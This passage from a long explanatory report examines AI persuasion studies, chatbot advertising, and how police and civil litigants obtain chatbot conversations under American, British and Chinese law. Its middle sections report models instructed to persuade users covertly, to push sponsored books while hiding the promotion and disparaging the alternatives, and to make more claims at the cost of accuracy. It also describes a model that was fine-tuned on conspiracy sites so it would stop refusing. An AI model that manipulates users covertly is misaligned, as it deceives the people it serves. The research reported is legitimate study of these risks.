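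The gain was largest for a small open model with 8 billion parameters. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. The 51% figure probably comes from this increase. The researchers also fine-tuned models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this produced no clear improvement.

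Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the opposite. They tested five kinds of text on 835 Americans, including arguments from an 8-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Further training on pairs of arguments, in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other, added only 0.03. Participants read finished texts instead of holding a conversation, and the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasively. Both papers show that records of past persuasion can improve a small model, but they differ on how to use those records.

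More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model cut the accuracy of the open models by about 2 percentage points. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more convincing, so falsehood itself doesn't seem to have been what persuaded people. It is more likely that a model that makes more claims in a conversation gets a larger share of them wrong.

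The researchers also estimated the effect of combining every technique. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

Ordinary chat logs are poor training data for political persuasion because they rarely record what a user believed before and after. A developer could guess from later messages whether a user's views changed, but people thank chatbots for many reasons, and a model trained on their approval may learn to flatter them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured beliefs by paying participants to fill in surveys, which any well-funded rival or political campaign could also do. A chatbot company with a billion users therefore gains only a limited advantage from its archive, though it can test new models on more people.

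Selling is different, because a purchase is a clear and valuable record of success. A company that can link conversations to purchases can collect this outcome data without asking anyone.

It could also keep such a record for each customer. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT*, built a system for an insurance agent that talks to the same customers every year about renewing their car insurance. The system stores earlier sessions, which sales strategies succeeded, what concessions the customer asked for, and how much the customer seemed to trust the agent. Before each reply, it looks up what worked on this person and why. If a customer had ignored appeals to the insurer's reputation but responded to a worked calculation, for example, the agent would start with the calculation. Everything the system learns about the customer stays in this record and the language model doesn't change,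 so a rival with an equally good model would start with no knowledge of the customer.

Kirti and colleagues' system beat other memory systems on every measure in their study, scoring 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with one language model and 4.74 with another. But the customers were 60 invented characters, and language models wrote most of their lines. Real buyers might respond differently to an agent that remembered ten years of haggling.

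### Waiting for an opening

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. ChatGPT's users choose their own topics, and a chatbot that suddenly brought up tax policy would annoy them. A company that wanted to influence its users quietly would have to wait for them to mention something relevant.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search, image generation and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used AI brought a description of themselves from their old chatbot, much as they could with the import prompts that Anthropic and Google offer. Everyone used the new chatbot for four weeks to get to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of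 them into three groups for another eight weeks, and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

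Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that covert argument would move support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21 points. The true effect of the covert argument could easily be zero.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added a daily economics story and suggestions for conversations about money, but by the end 40% had still never seen the argument. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen the subject partly because it is easy to work into a chat about jobs or bills. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in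 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

Rarity explains only part of the small effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the effect came entirely through those people, its size for each of them would be the overall effect divided by that share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that mentioned basic income came to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. When the researchers asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Covert persuasion can therefore work reasonably well if people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

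One part of the experiment tested whether logs help a company find openings to persuade people. The researchers applied the chatbot's covert instructions to each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often it would have found a chance to argue. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was not measurably more persuaded than the second.

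The covert campaign also made people slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else during the eight weeks, so any effect on use might take longer to appear.

Companies could do some things that this experiment did not test. The chatbot had at most 12 weeks of contact with each user, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. The researchers changed only its instructions, so it had not learned from earlier attempts which arguments worked. Every participant's chatbot could use the description that participant had brought, so the experiment had no comparison group without personal information. Each person heard about only one policy, while a company could nudge users slightly in the same political direction on every subject. The company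 would then have many more chances to persuade them, although outsiders could detect this more easily by sending the chatbot the same questions over time. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary than ordinary users.

Even perfectly timed persuasion would not depend much on stored logs. If Dana asks about sick pay tonight, the company can see that from tonight's message. Stored logs help mainly when the right moment comes later, for example when they show that a car lease ends in March. Most of the advantage in timing comes from being the service Dana is using.

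### An experiment with sponsored books

A seller does not have to work out when to pitch to someone who is already shopping. A person who asks a chatbot to recommend a novel, for example, wants to hear about products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined how a chatbot can persuade such a customer.

Researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The participants believed they would receive the book they chose. For each participant, the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models, which showed its recommendations in a row of pictures.

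| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Score for spotting the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

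Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The score in the last column is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Labels and a warning reduced that share by 5.7 percentage points, but the reduction could have been due to chance. The secretive chatbot was less effective than the open one but still much more effective than placing sponsored books first, and few people noticed what it was doing. The five models were about equally effective.

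After choosing, participants could exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions, so people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choice about as much as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 1 point after the ordinary search.

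The models often succeeded by talking down the alternatives. They added warnings to books that were not sponsored, or described them flatly in a sentence or two. In conversations where they did this more, people were more likely to pick a sponsored book. Tailoring the pitch to the customer was also associated with success, but less strongly. The models chose their own tactics, so they may have used more of them with customers who were easier to persuade.

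The models had no logs of earlier conversations with the customers, and the researchers assigned the sponsorships at random, so many of the sponsored books must have suited their readers badly. Salvi and colleagues expect that sponsored recommendations would work even better if a shop matched them to each customer's tastes. Matching may do less harm too, if the customer ends up with a book worth reading. The low stakes also limit what the result shows about larger purchases. A person choosing a free e-book in an 11-minute study has little reason to resist a suggestion, and Dana would presumably be more careful about an insurance policy that costs £40 a month.

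### How the companies use chats for advertising

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026. They reached an annual rate of $1 billion in revenue in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users, so the business was still small for its audience. The number of advertisers grew from about 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 by 21 October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. The ads reach 83 countries according to the same article, and 89 according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

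OpenAI sells advertisers the chance to reach people at the right time. It said in its August announcement that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software for a business or planning a renovation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the system that selects the ads uses a language model to work out what a person wants from several messages in a row, then holds an auction among advertisers. The system reads several messages because people often reveal what they want gradually. Someone who asks about damp walls, then about a builder's quote and then about how long a loan takes to arrive is a better prospect for a lender than any one of those questions would suggest. OpenAI can do this with the current conversation, and in Europe it also uses past chats to choose ads for people who have consented.

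OpenAI is also improving its records of which ads work. In October it added measurement tools and partnerships for attribution, working out which ad led to a purchase, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Attribution gives OpenAI the kind of outcome data that Hackenburg and colleagues had to collect through surveys, and the data grows with every sale. OpenAI can use it to choose ads. If OpenAI also used it to train ChatGPT's own replies, the chatbot would become something like the persuasive bookseller.

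OpenAI has ruled that out. When it announced its plans in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would be separate and clearly labelled. It also promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, to let people turn off personalised ads, and to keep ads away from under-18s and from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. On these terms, Dana shouldn't see an insurance ad beside a question about the hospital letter, but could see one the next day beside a question about household budgets. Whether the earlier chat could influence the choice of that ad would depend on how OpenAI treats sensitive material in past conversations, which outsiders can check less easily than where an ad appears.

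Advertisers could still learn about users' conversations even if OpenAI keeps its promise not to share them. If a lender's ad appears only in conversations about debt, the lender can guess that anyone who clicks on it was asking about debt. How much an advertiser can learn this way depends on how narrowly OpenAI lets it choose its audience.

Meta makes broader use of chats. In December 2025 it began using conversations with its assistant to personalise content and ads on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, though at first it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for boots. The policy also covers some conversations through Meta's smart glasses, according to Axios. Meta excludes conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and religion, which is a meaningful restriction, but people can reveal the same facts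 while talking about something else. Zaman and Garimella's model, for example, could often infer a person's religion from a whole chat history. Meta now also offers an "Incognito Chat" mode, which it says processes questions without storing them.

Google sells ads alongside the AI-written answers in its search engine, and Axios reports that it is exploring ads in its Gemini chatbot too. In 2025 Google said on Gemini's privacy page that it did not use chats there to show ads, and promised to tell users clearly if that changed. Google has more to gain than most companies from using chats this way, because Gemini can combine them with a person's other Google data. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers.

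OpenAI is in the best position to find out how much past conversations add to advertising. Among the Europeans who have agreed to the use of their past chats, it could choose ads for some using only the current conversation, then compare sales with the rest. The difference might be as small as the gain from personal details in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. Advertisers who bid in OpenAI's auctions would have good reason to want the answer, as would anyone deciding whether to consent.

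## How police and governments obtain conversations

OpenAI can decide whether Dana's old conversations affect the ads Dana sees, but it has much less choice when an investigator sends a valid legal demand. Suppose American agents are investigating a supplier for false invoices and suspect that Dana, who keeps the books for one of its customers, knew about them. The agents might want to know who owns the ChatGPT account, when Dana used it, and what Dana asked about the invoices. American law requires a stronger justification for obtaining what Dana asked than for identifying the account's owner.

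American rules apply to Dana even in Leeds, because OpenAI's American company serves users in Britain. According to its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026), the American company serves most users, while a separate Irish company serves those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

### What each kind of demand obtains

Companies distinguish content requests, which ask for prompts, replies and files, from non-content requests, which ask for account details.

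| Demand | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, agency or grand jury, usually without a judge | Name, email address, payment details, times of use and internet addresses |
| Court order | A judge, given specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an investigation | Any other non-content records about the account |
| Search warrant | A judge, given probable cause | Prompts, replies and files, as well as account details |
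| Emergency request | The company itself | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury |
| Preservation request | The agency alone | Nothing yet, but the company keeps a copy for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Limited information about the user's identity |
| Order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | Usually a special court that works in secret | Content and account details |

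Probable cause means a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A request to OpenAI must also identify the account unambiguously, describe the records and state the period they cover, and OpenAI hands over only what the request specifies. If Dana had uploaded the hospital letter in another month, a warrant limited to the weeks of the invoices would not cover it, but a warrant for the whole account would.

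An AI account can contain much more than chats, as Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said at a meeting described in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). An AI agent connected to someone's email, browser or workplace messages may have access to private correspondence, screenshots and login details. Police can get this material from the AI company only if the company keeps it and can link it to a user.

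The emergency exception allows a company to disclose data but does not oblige it to. The requesting agency must explain why it has no time to get a warrant and how the data would prevent the harm. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI can also contact the police without being asked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised because the company had not told police about an account it banned eight months before the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

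A preservation request can keep a chat from being erased after a user deletes it. If Dana deleted the invoice conversation on Tuesday and the agents' request arrived on Wednesday, OpenAI would probably still have the text, because it schedules deleted chats for removal within 30 days. The agents would then have up to 180 days to get a warrant from a judge. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, except when the law forbids it or in exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. Judges can order a company not to tell the user, so some users learn of a disclosure only after it happens.

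Police in Leeds could seek Dana's chats in several ways. They could send OpenAI a British order, which the company may accept if the order would bind a company in Britain and American law allows it to comply. They could also ask the American government to obtain the data through its own courts under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but this process is usually slow. Finally, if they were investigating a serious crime, they could use an agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since October 2022, that lets British agencies send orders directly to American companies.

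Companies can report national security demands only in broad bands. The law offers them a choice of formats, and the narrowest bands come with the longest delay. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The true number of demands could be zero or as high as 249, which is more than three times the 75 ordinary content requests OpenAI received in the same six months. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 demands for all of 2024, and it published that figure after a year's delay.

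### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots

Many of these rules come from the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 without chatbots in mind. The Act covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, as email providers do, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. It forbids these companies to disclose the contents of customers' communications except in listed circumstances, and it sets out what the government must obtain before it can compel disclosure.

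In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, argues that the Act covers chatbot conversations. Pfefferkorn relies partly on the scholars Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who conclude from the Act's history that a message can count as a communication even if no second person receives it. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years and have counted search queries as content. A prompt closely resembles a search query. On this view, ChatGPT's replies are content too.

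This argument is weakest on whether OpenAI is a provider that the Act covers. A company can receive electronic communications through its website without being one. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become either kind of provider by receiving customers' data through its booking site. OpenAI could argue that it does more than JetBlue, since processing what customers send is its main service. But the Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the company holds it solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to look at the contents for other purposes. OpenAI may train on Dana's chats, but by default not on those of business customers. The Act might therefore protect an employer's conversations more clearly than Dana's.

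The government appears to accept that the Act applies. When an agent sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in Maine in 2025, the supporting affidavit cited the Act's sections on both kinds of provider, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. But on 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California hearing the civil lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge was deciding whether to keep court documents secret, and OpenAI had the burden of proof, so the ruling does not settle the question for police requests.

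If the Act does not apply, a chatbot company could give conversations to the police voluntarily, unless its own promises or other privacy laws prevent it. Police might also try to obtain the content of conversations with a subpoena. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant or its equivalent, but policies differ between companies and can change. According to Pfefferkorn, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which leaves open whether a subpoena would be enough to get someone's conversations with Grok.

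### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution, where it applies, protects people more durably than a company policy does. It prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime generally requires a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily hand to someone else. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in two cases in the 1970s. It held that police had not conducted a search when they obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank, or when they obtained from a telephone company the numbers another man had dialled.

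If the doctrine covered chatbots, Dana's chats would have no more constitutional protection than a deposit slip. But the U.S. Supreme Court has narrowed it twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court ruled that police need a warrant for a week of records showing which phone masts a person's phone had connected to. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026.

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to produce location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first provided anonymous records for 19 people. The police looked more closely at nine of them, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had carried out a search, although the data covered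 only two hours.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, declined to apply the third-party doctrine mainly because location records reveal far more than bank slips and because a person who uses an ordinary phone service is not really sharing information with its provider. She also compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

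This reasoning fits chatbots in several respects. Chats can reveal a person's health, religion and politics, as Zaman and Garimella's experiment showed. Users can reopen, export and delete their chats, much as Google's users could edit their location records. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn location tracking on. Kagan replied that almost everything people do on a phone, including sending an email, requires a similar choice. Her reply would also apply to signing up for ChatGPT.

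But Dana sends ChatGPT a question because OpenAI's computers will read and answer it, and OpenAI warns users that people may review what they write. A prosecutor could compare this to telling a bank about one's finances. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that Google was a party to a business relationship with Chatrie, like the bank in the 1970s case, and could use his location data for advertising. The majority protected the data anyway, so a company's use of chats for training or advertising probably would not leave them unprotected. A more serious difference from location data is that the company's software takes part in the conversation, which the Court did not consider.

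Alito also pointed out that Google gave the police a spreadsheet of facts about people's movements rather than the location files themselves. He argued that Chatrie did not own those facts, just as the author of a private memoir could not stop a proofreader from telling police where the author had been. That argument is weaker for chats, because police who request content are seeking the user's own words.

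Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority's result but would have abandoned the third-party doctrine and asked whether the records were Chatrie's property. He stressed that Chatrie could edit, export and delete the records, and that Google described them as "your" information in its terms. This test might protect chats more securely than Kagan's, but it might not cover a memory or safety score that the company itself derived.

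Lawyers still disagree about how far courts will extend the decision. One section heading in TeachPrivacy's commentary refers to the "slow death" of the third-party doctrine. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, panellists at a 2026 privacy conference thought existing rulings already required a warrant for chats but called the question open. Pfefferkorn, writing before the *Chatrie* ruling, expected years of litigation whatever the result, because many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

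Even a clear ruling in favour of users would leave gaps in their protection. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. Courts often admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, and most of the appeal judges in the case thought these officers had. The Fourth Amendment also generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States. Dana, a British resident with no stated American connection, would therefore depend more on OpenAI's own policy and on the Stored Communications Act, which a federal appeals court has held also protects foreigners' data.

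### The Maine warrant

In Chatrie's case, police started with a place and time but no suspect. Investigators had two prompts to work from when they sought the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which *Forbes* reported in October 2025.

Agents at US Homeland Security Investigations had been trying since 2019 to identify a person who helped run at least 15 hidden websites, some containing child sexual abuse material. The sites had at least 300,000 users, according to heise's *Precedent*. An undercover agent chatted with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted some of its responses into the chat. One of the two prompts asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The other produced a humorous poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump.

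Neither text had anything to do with the crime, but they were useful because hardly anyone else would have received the same replies. The agents obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to find the account and hand over its other conversations, the associated names and addresses, and any payment data. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Accounts differ on how much the spreadsheet mattered. Abdalla writes that the request helped solve the case, but heise reports that agents could identify the man without it, from remarks in the undercover chats about living in Germany for seven years and about his father's service in Afghanistan. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* states that the government believed it already knew who he was, and so did not ask OpenAI for identifying information. That conflicts with heise's account and with the description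 of the warrant that Pfefferkorn quotes from *Forbes*. Prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man who had worked at an American air base in Germany.

In an ordinary search, police name a suspect, show a judge why they suspect that person, and ask for the suspect's records. In a reverse search, they start with a clue and ask a company which of its users match it. Lawyers object that such a search can expose many people whom nobody had reason to suspect. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn gives the example of asking Google for everyone who searched for an address where an arson took place. The results might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza.

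Pfefferkorn thinks the Maine warrant avoided this problem. The agents were looking for one person, they had evidence linking that person to a serious crime, and the long, unusual replies made a false match very unlikely.

If police had a vaguer clue, they might ask OpenAI for everyone who had asked ChatGPT how to disable a particular burglar alarm. If one user in a million asked that in a given week, the request would return 1,200 accounts from a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. Most would probably belong to people who had moved house or forgotten a code, and a warrant that also covered their other conversations would reveal much more about them than a list of phones near a credit union.

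OpenAI's rule that a request must "unambiguously identify" the account should exclude a demand like this. But the Maine case suggests that OpenAI can search its logs for particular text, and Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account this way could presumably find many. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorise reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* established that a reverse location search is a search under the Fourth Amendment, but left the lower court to judge whether each step was reasonable, and so whether the amendment was violated.

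Police can adopt a method like this quickly. Google received its first warrant for data on phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location data onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. A chatbot company that kept no searchable text could say the same, but it would lose much of what makes logs useful for training and memory.

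The warrant for Grok data was conventional because the FBI already had a suspect. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, agents obtained the prompts that a man had allegedly used to make more than 200 sexual videos of a woman without her consent. Court Watch reports that the warrant was for X, the social network, while Pfefferkorn says it went to xAI, which belongs to the same corporate group. The warrant remains sealed, so outsiders cannot see which law the agents relied on. The prompts were direct evidence of the alleged conduct, whereas those in the Maine case were used only to find an account.

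### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes its counts every six months. These figures come from its reports for early 2024, late 2024 and late 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* page for early 2026. OpenAI gave the user totals during or near each period, and the last column is all requests divided by the user total.

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | All | Weekly ChatGPT users | Requests per 100 million users |
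|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 37 | – | – |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 | 300 million | 24 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 | 800 million | 39 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | 900 million | 88 |

Between late 2024 and early 2026, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled while requests rose elevenfold, so user growth explains only part of the increase. From late 2025 to early 2026, requests rose about 2.6-fold while users grew by only about an eighth. Publicity about the Maine warrant may have encouraged other investigators, as Pfefferkorn predicted, but the counts alone do not explain why agencies asked more often.

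In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed the contents of only 84 accounts, about one for every 9.5 million weekly users. It provided data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests (83%) and 146 of the 224 non-content requests (65%). OpenAI does not explain in its report why it provided no data for the other requests. It may have challenged some of them and found no matching account for others.

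Anthropic received far fewer requests in those six months, with 2 for content, 20 for account details and none for emergencies. This could be partly because it has fewer consumers and tells agencies to go directly to its customers where possible, since many of those customers are companies with their own records. Anthropic provided data for both content requests and for 7 of the 20 others. That is 35% of non-content requests, against 65% at OpenAI, but with only 20 requests, a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

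### What the counts leave out

One request can cover several people or many years of conversation. The 2 content requests Anthropic reported covered 8 accounts. OpenAI's counts do not show how many messages it handed over, which countries asked, what crimes they were investigating, or whether any request was a reverse search. OpenAI also omits preservation requests, while Anthropic reported 7, covering 29 accounts.

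Most of what OpenAI sends towards the authorities isn't in the table. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. These reports come from the company's own monitoring, so no judge approves them in advance.

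Police can also bypass the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes a suspect who, according to police, gave them a passcode and permission to search a device. They found conversations on it in which the suspect had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. A developer's figures don't include searches like this, or cases where police get the logs from an employer or from a company that built its product on the developer's model.

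Request counts are most useful for spotting trends at one company. Readers can learn little from them about whether OpenAI resists bad requests, because it does not publish which requests it challenged or its reasons for refusing. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would contest a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status, and whether it would fight an order forbidding it to tell the user. The answers would reveal more about OpenAI's leverage than the total number of requests does.

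### Access under Chinese law

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are subject to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Because of that phrase, the text does not quite require companies to hand over anything the state wants, although Western governments often cite it as proof that they must. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies, after strict approval procedures, collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

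The main difference from the United States is who can check the state. An American company can challenge a warrant before an independent judge, and OpenAI can publish, within limits, how often the government requests user data. A Chinese company has no comparable court in which to resist the security services, which answer to the Communist Party. DeepSeek has published no such counts, so outsiders can establish that Chinese agencies have the power to demand its logs but not how often they use it.

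DeepSeek's privacy policy stated in 2025 that the company stored personal data on servers in China. If Dana had asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the hospital letter, Chinese authorities could seek the conversation without involving a British or American court. British police might find it harder to get, since China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving stored data to foreign police or courts without official approval.

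Access to conversations depends more on who runs a model and where they keep the logs than on the country where it was trained. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. If Dana's employer ran one on its own computers in Leeds, DeepSeek would receive no conversation logs, and the Chinese state would not gain access to them merely because a Chinese company had trained the model. If an American company hosted the same model, agents would send their warrant to that company.

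## How conversations become evidence in civil lawsuits

The parties to a civil lawsuit, like the police, can demand old conversations. Each side must hand over documents that bear on the dispute, in a stage that American courts call discovery. If Dana lost the bookkeeping job and sued, the employer's lawyers could ask for the chats about the hospital letter and the email to the manager.

Lawyers have started to request chatbot conversations as evidence. The *Washington Post* found such conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), and the real number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. In one case, a teenager called R.K.C. in court papers sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over social media addiction, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT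 history. He had asked the chatbot to explain his father's remark that if a million-dollar settlement didn't make him happy, nothing would. He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, said the messages did not affect the outcome.

The simplest way to get someone's chats is to ask that person for them. A litigant can also subpoena the chatbot company. OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena to come from one of two courts in California or go through a California court first. Its other conditions resemble those for police requests, but it may also refuse a subpoena for an opponent's chats if the litigant has not first tried to get them from the opponent.

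The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI generally cannot give Dana's chats to the employer without consent, so the employer has to get them from Dana.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The largest demand for chatbot logs so far came in a copyright case. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of the newspaper's articles. Book authors and other publishers, including the *Daily News* and the *Chicago Tribune*, brought similar claims. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT repeats passages of their work to users, which lawyers call regurgitation. Users' conversations are the best evidence of how often that happens.

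In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chats that contained their work. OpenAI said it could not identify those chats. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages discovery in the case, ordered the company to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that privacy laws required OpenAI to erase, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. When OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, she refused within days, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

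OpenAI did not tell users about the order until 5 June, more than three weeks after it was issued, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers. Large businesses and universities on the Enterprise and Edu plans were exempt, as were API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore took the power to delete conversations from consumers but not from the customers with the strongest contracts.

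OpenAI called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation, according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025), because it overrode users' choices in order to give the publishers an advantage in the lawsuit. The publishers replied that deleted chats might contain evidence of the copying they alleged. On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, sided with them. He thought it was a "permissible inference" that some people delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported.

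Stein's inference is reasonable for someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall, but people like Dana delete chats for other reasons. The relevant question for the case was whether deleted chats contained more copied articles than the rest. Wang had the two sides test this on a sample, but the result is blacked out in the public court papers.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) left two exceptions. OpenAI must keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain. It must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers named, among them dnyuz.com and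 newsnow.com, wherever the users are. If Dana had deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI could have erased it that autumn, but it would still have had to keep the same chat if someone in Ohio had deleted it that day.

### Twenty million conversations

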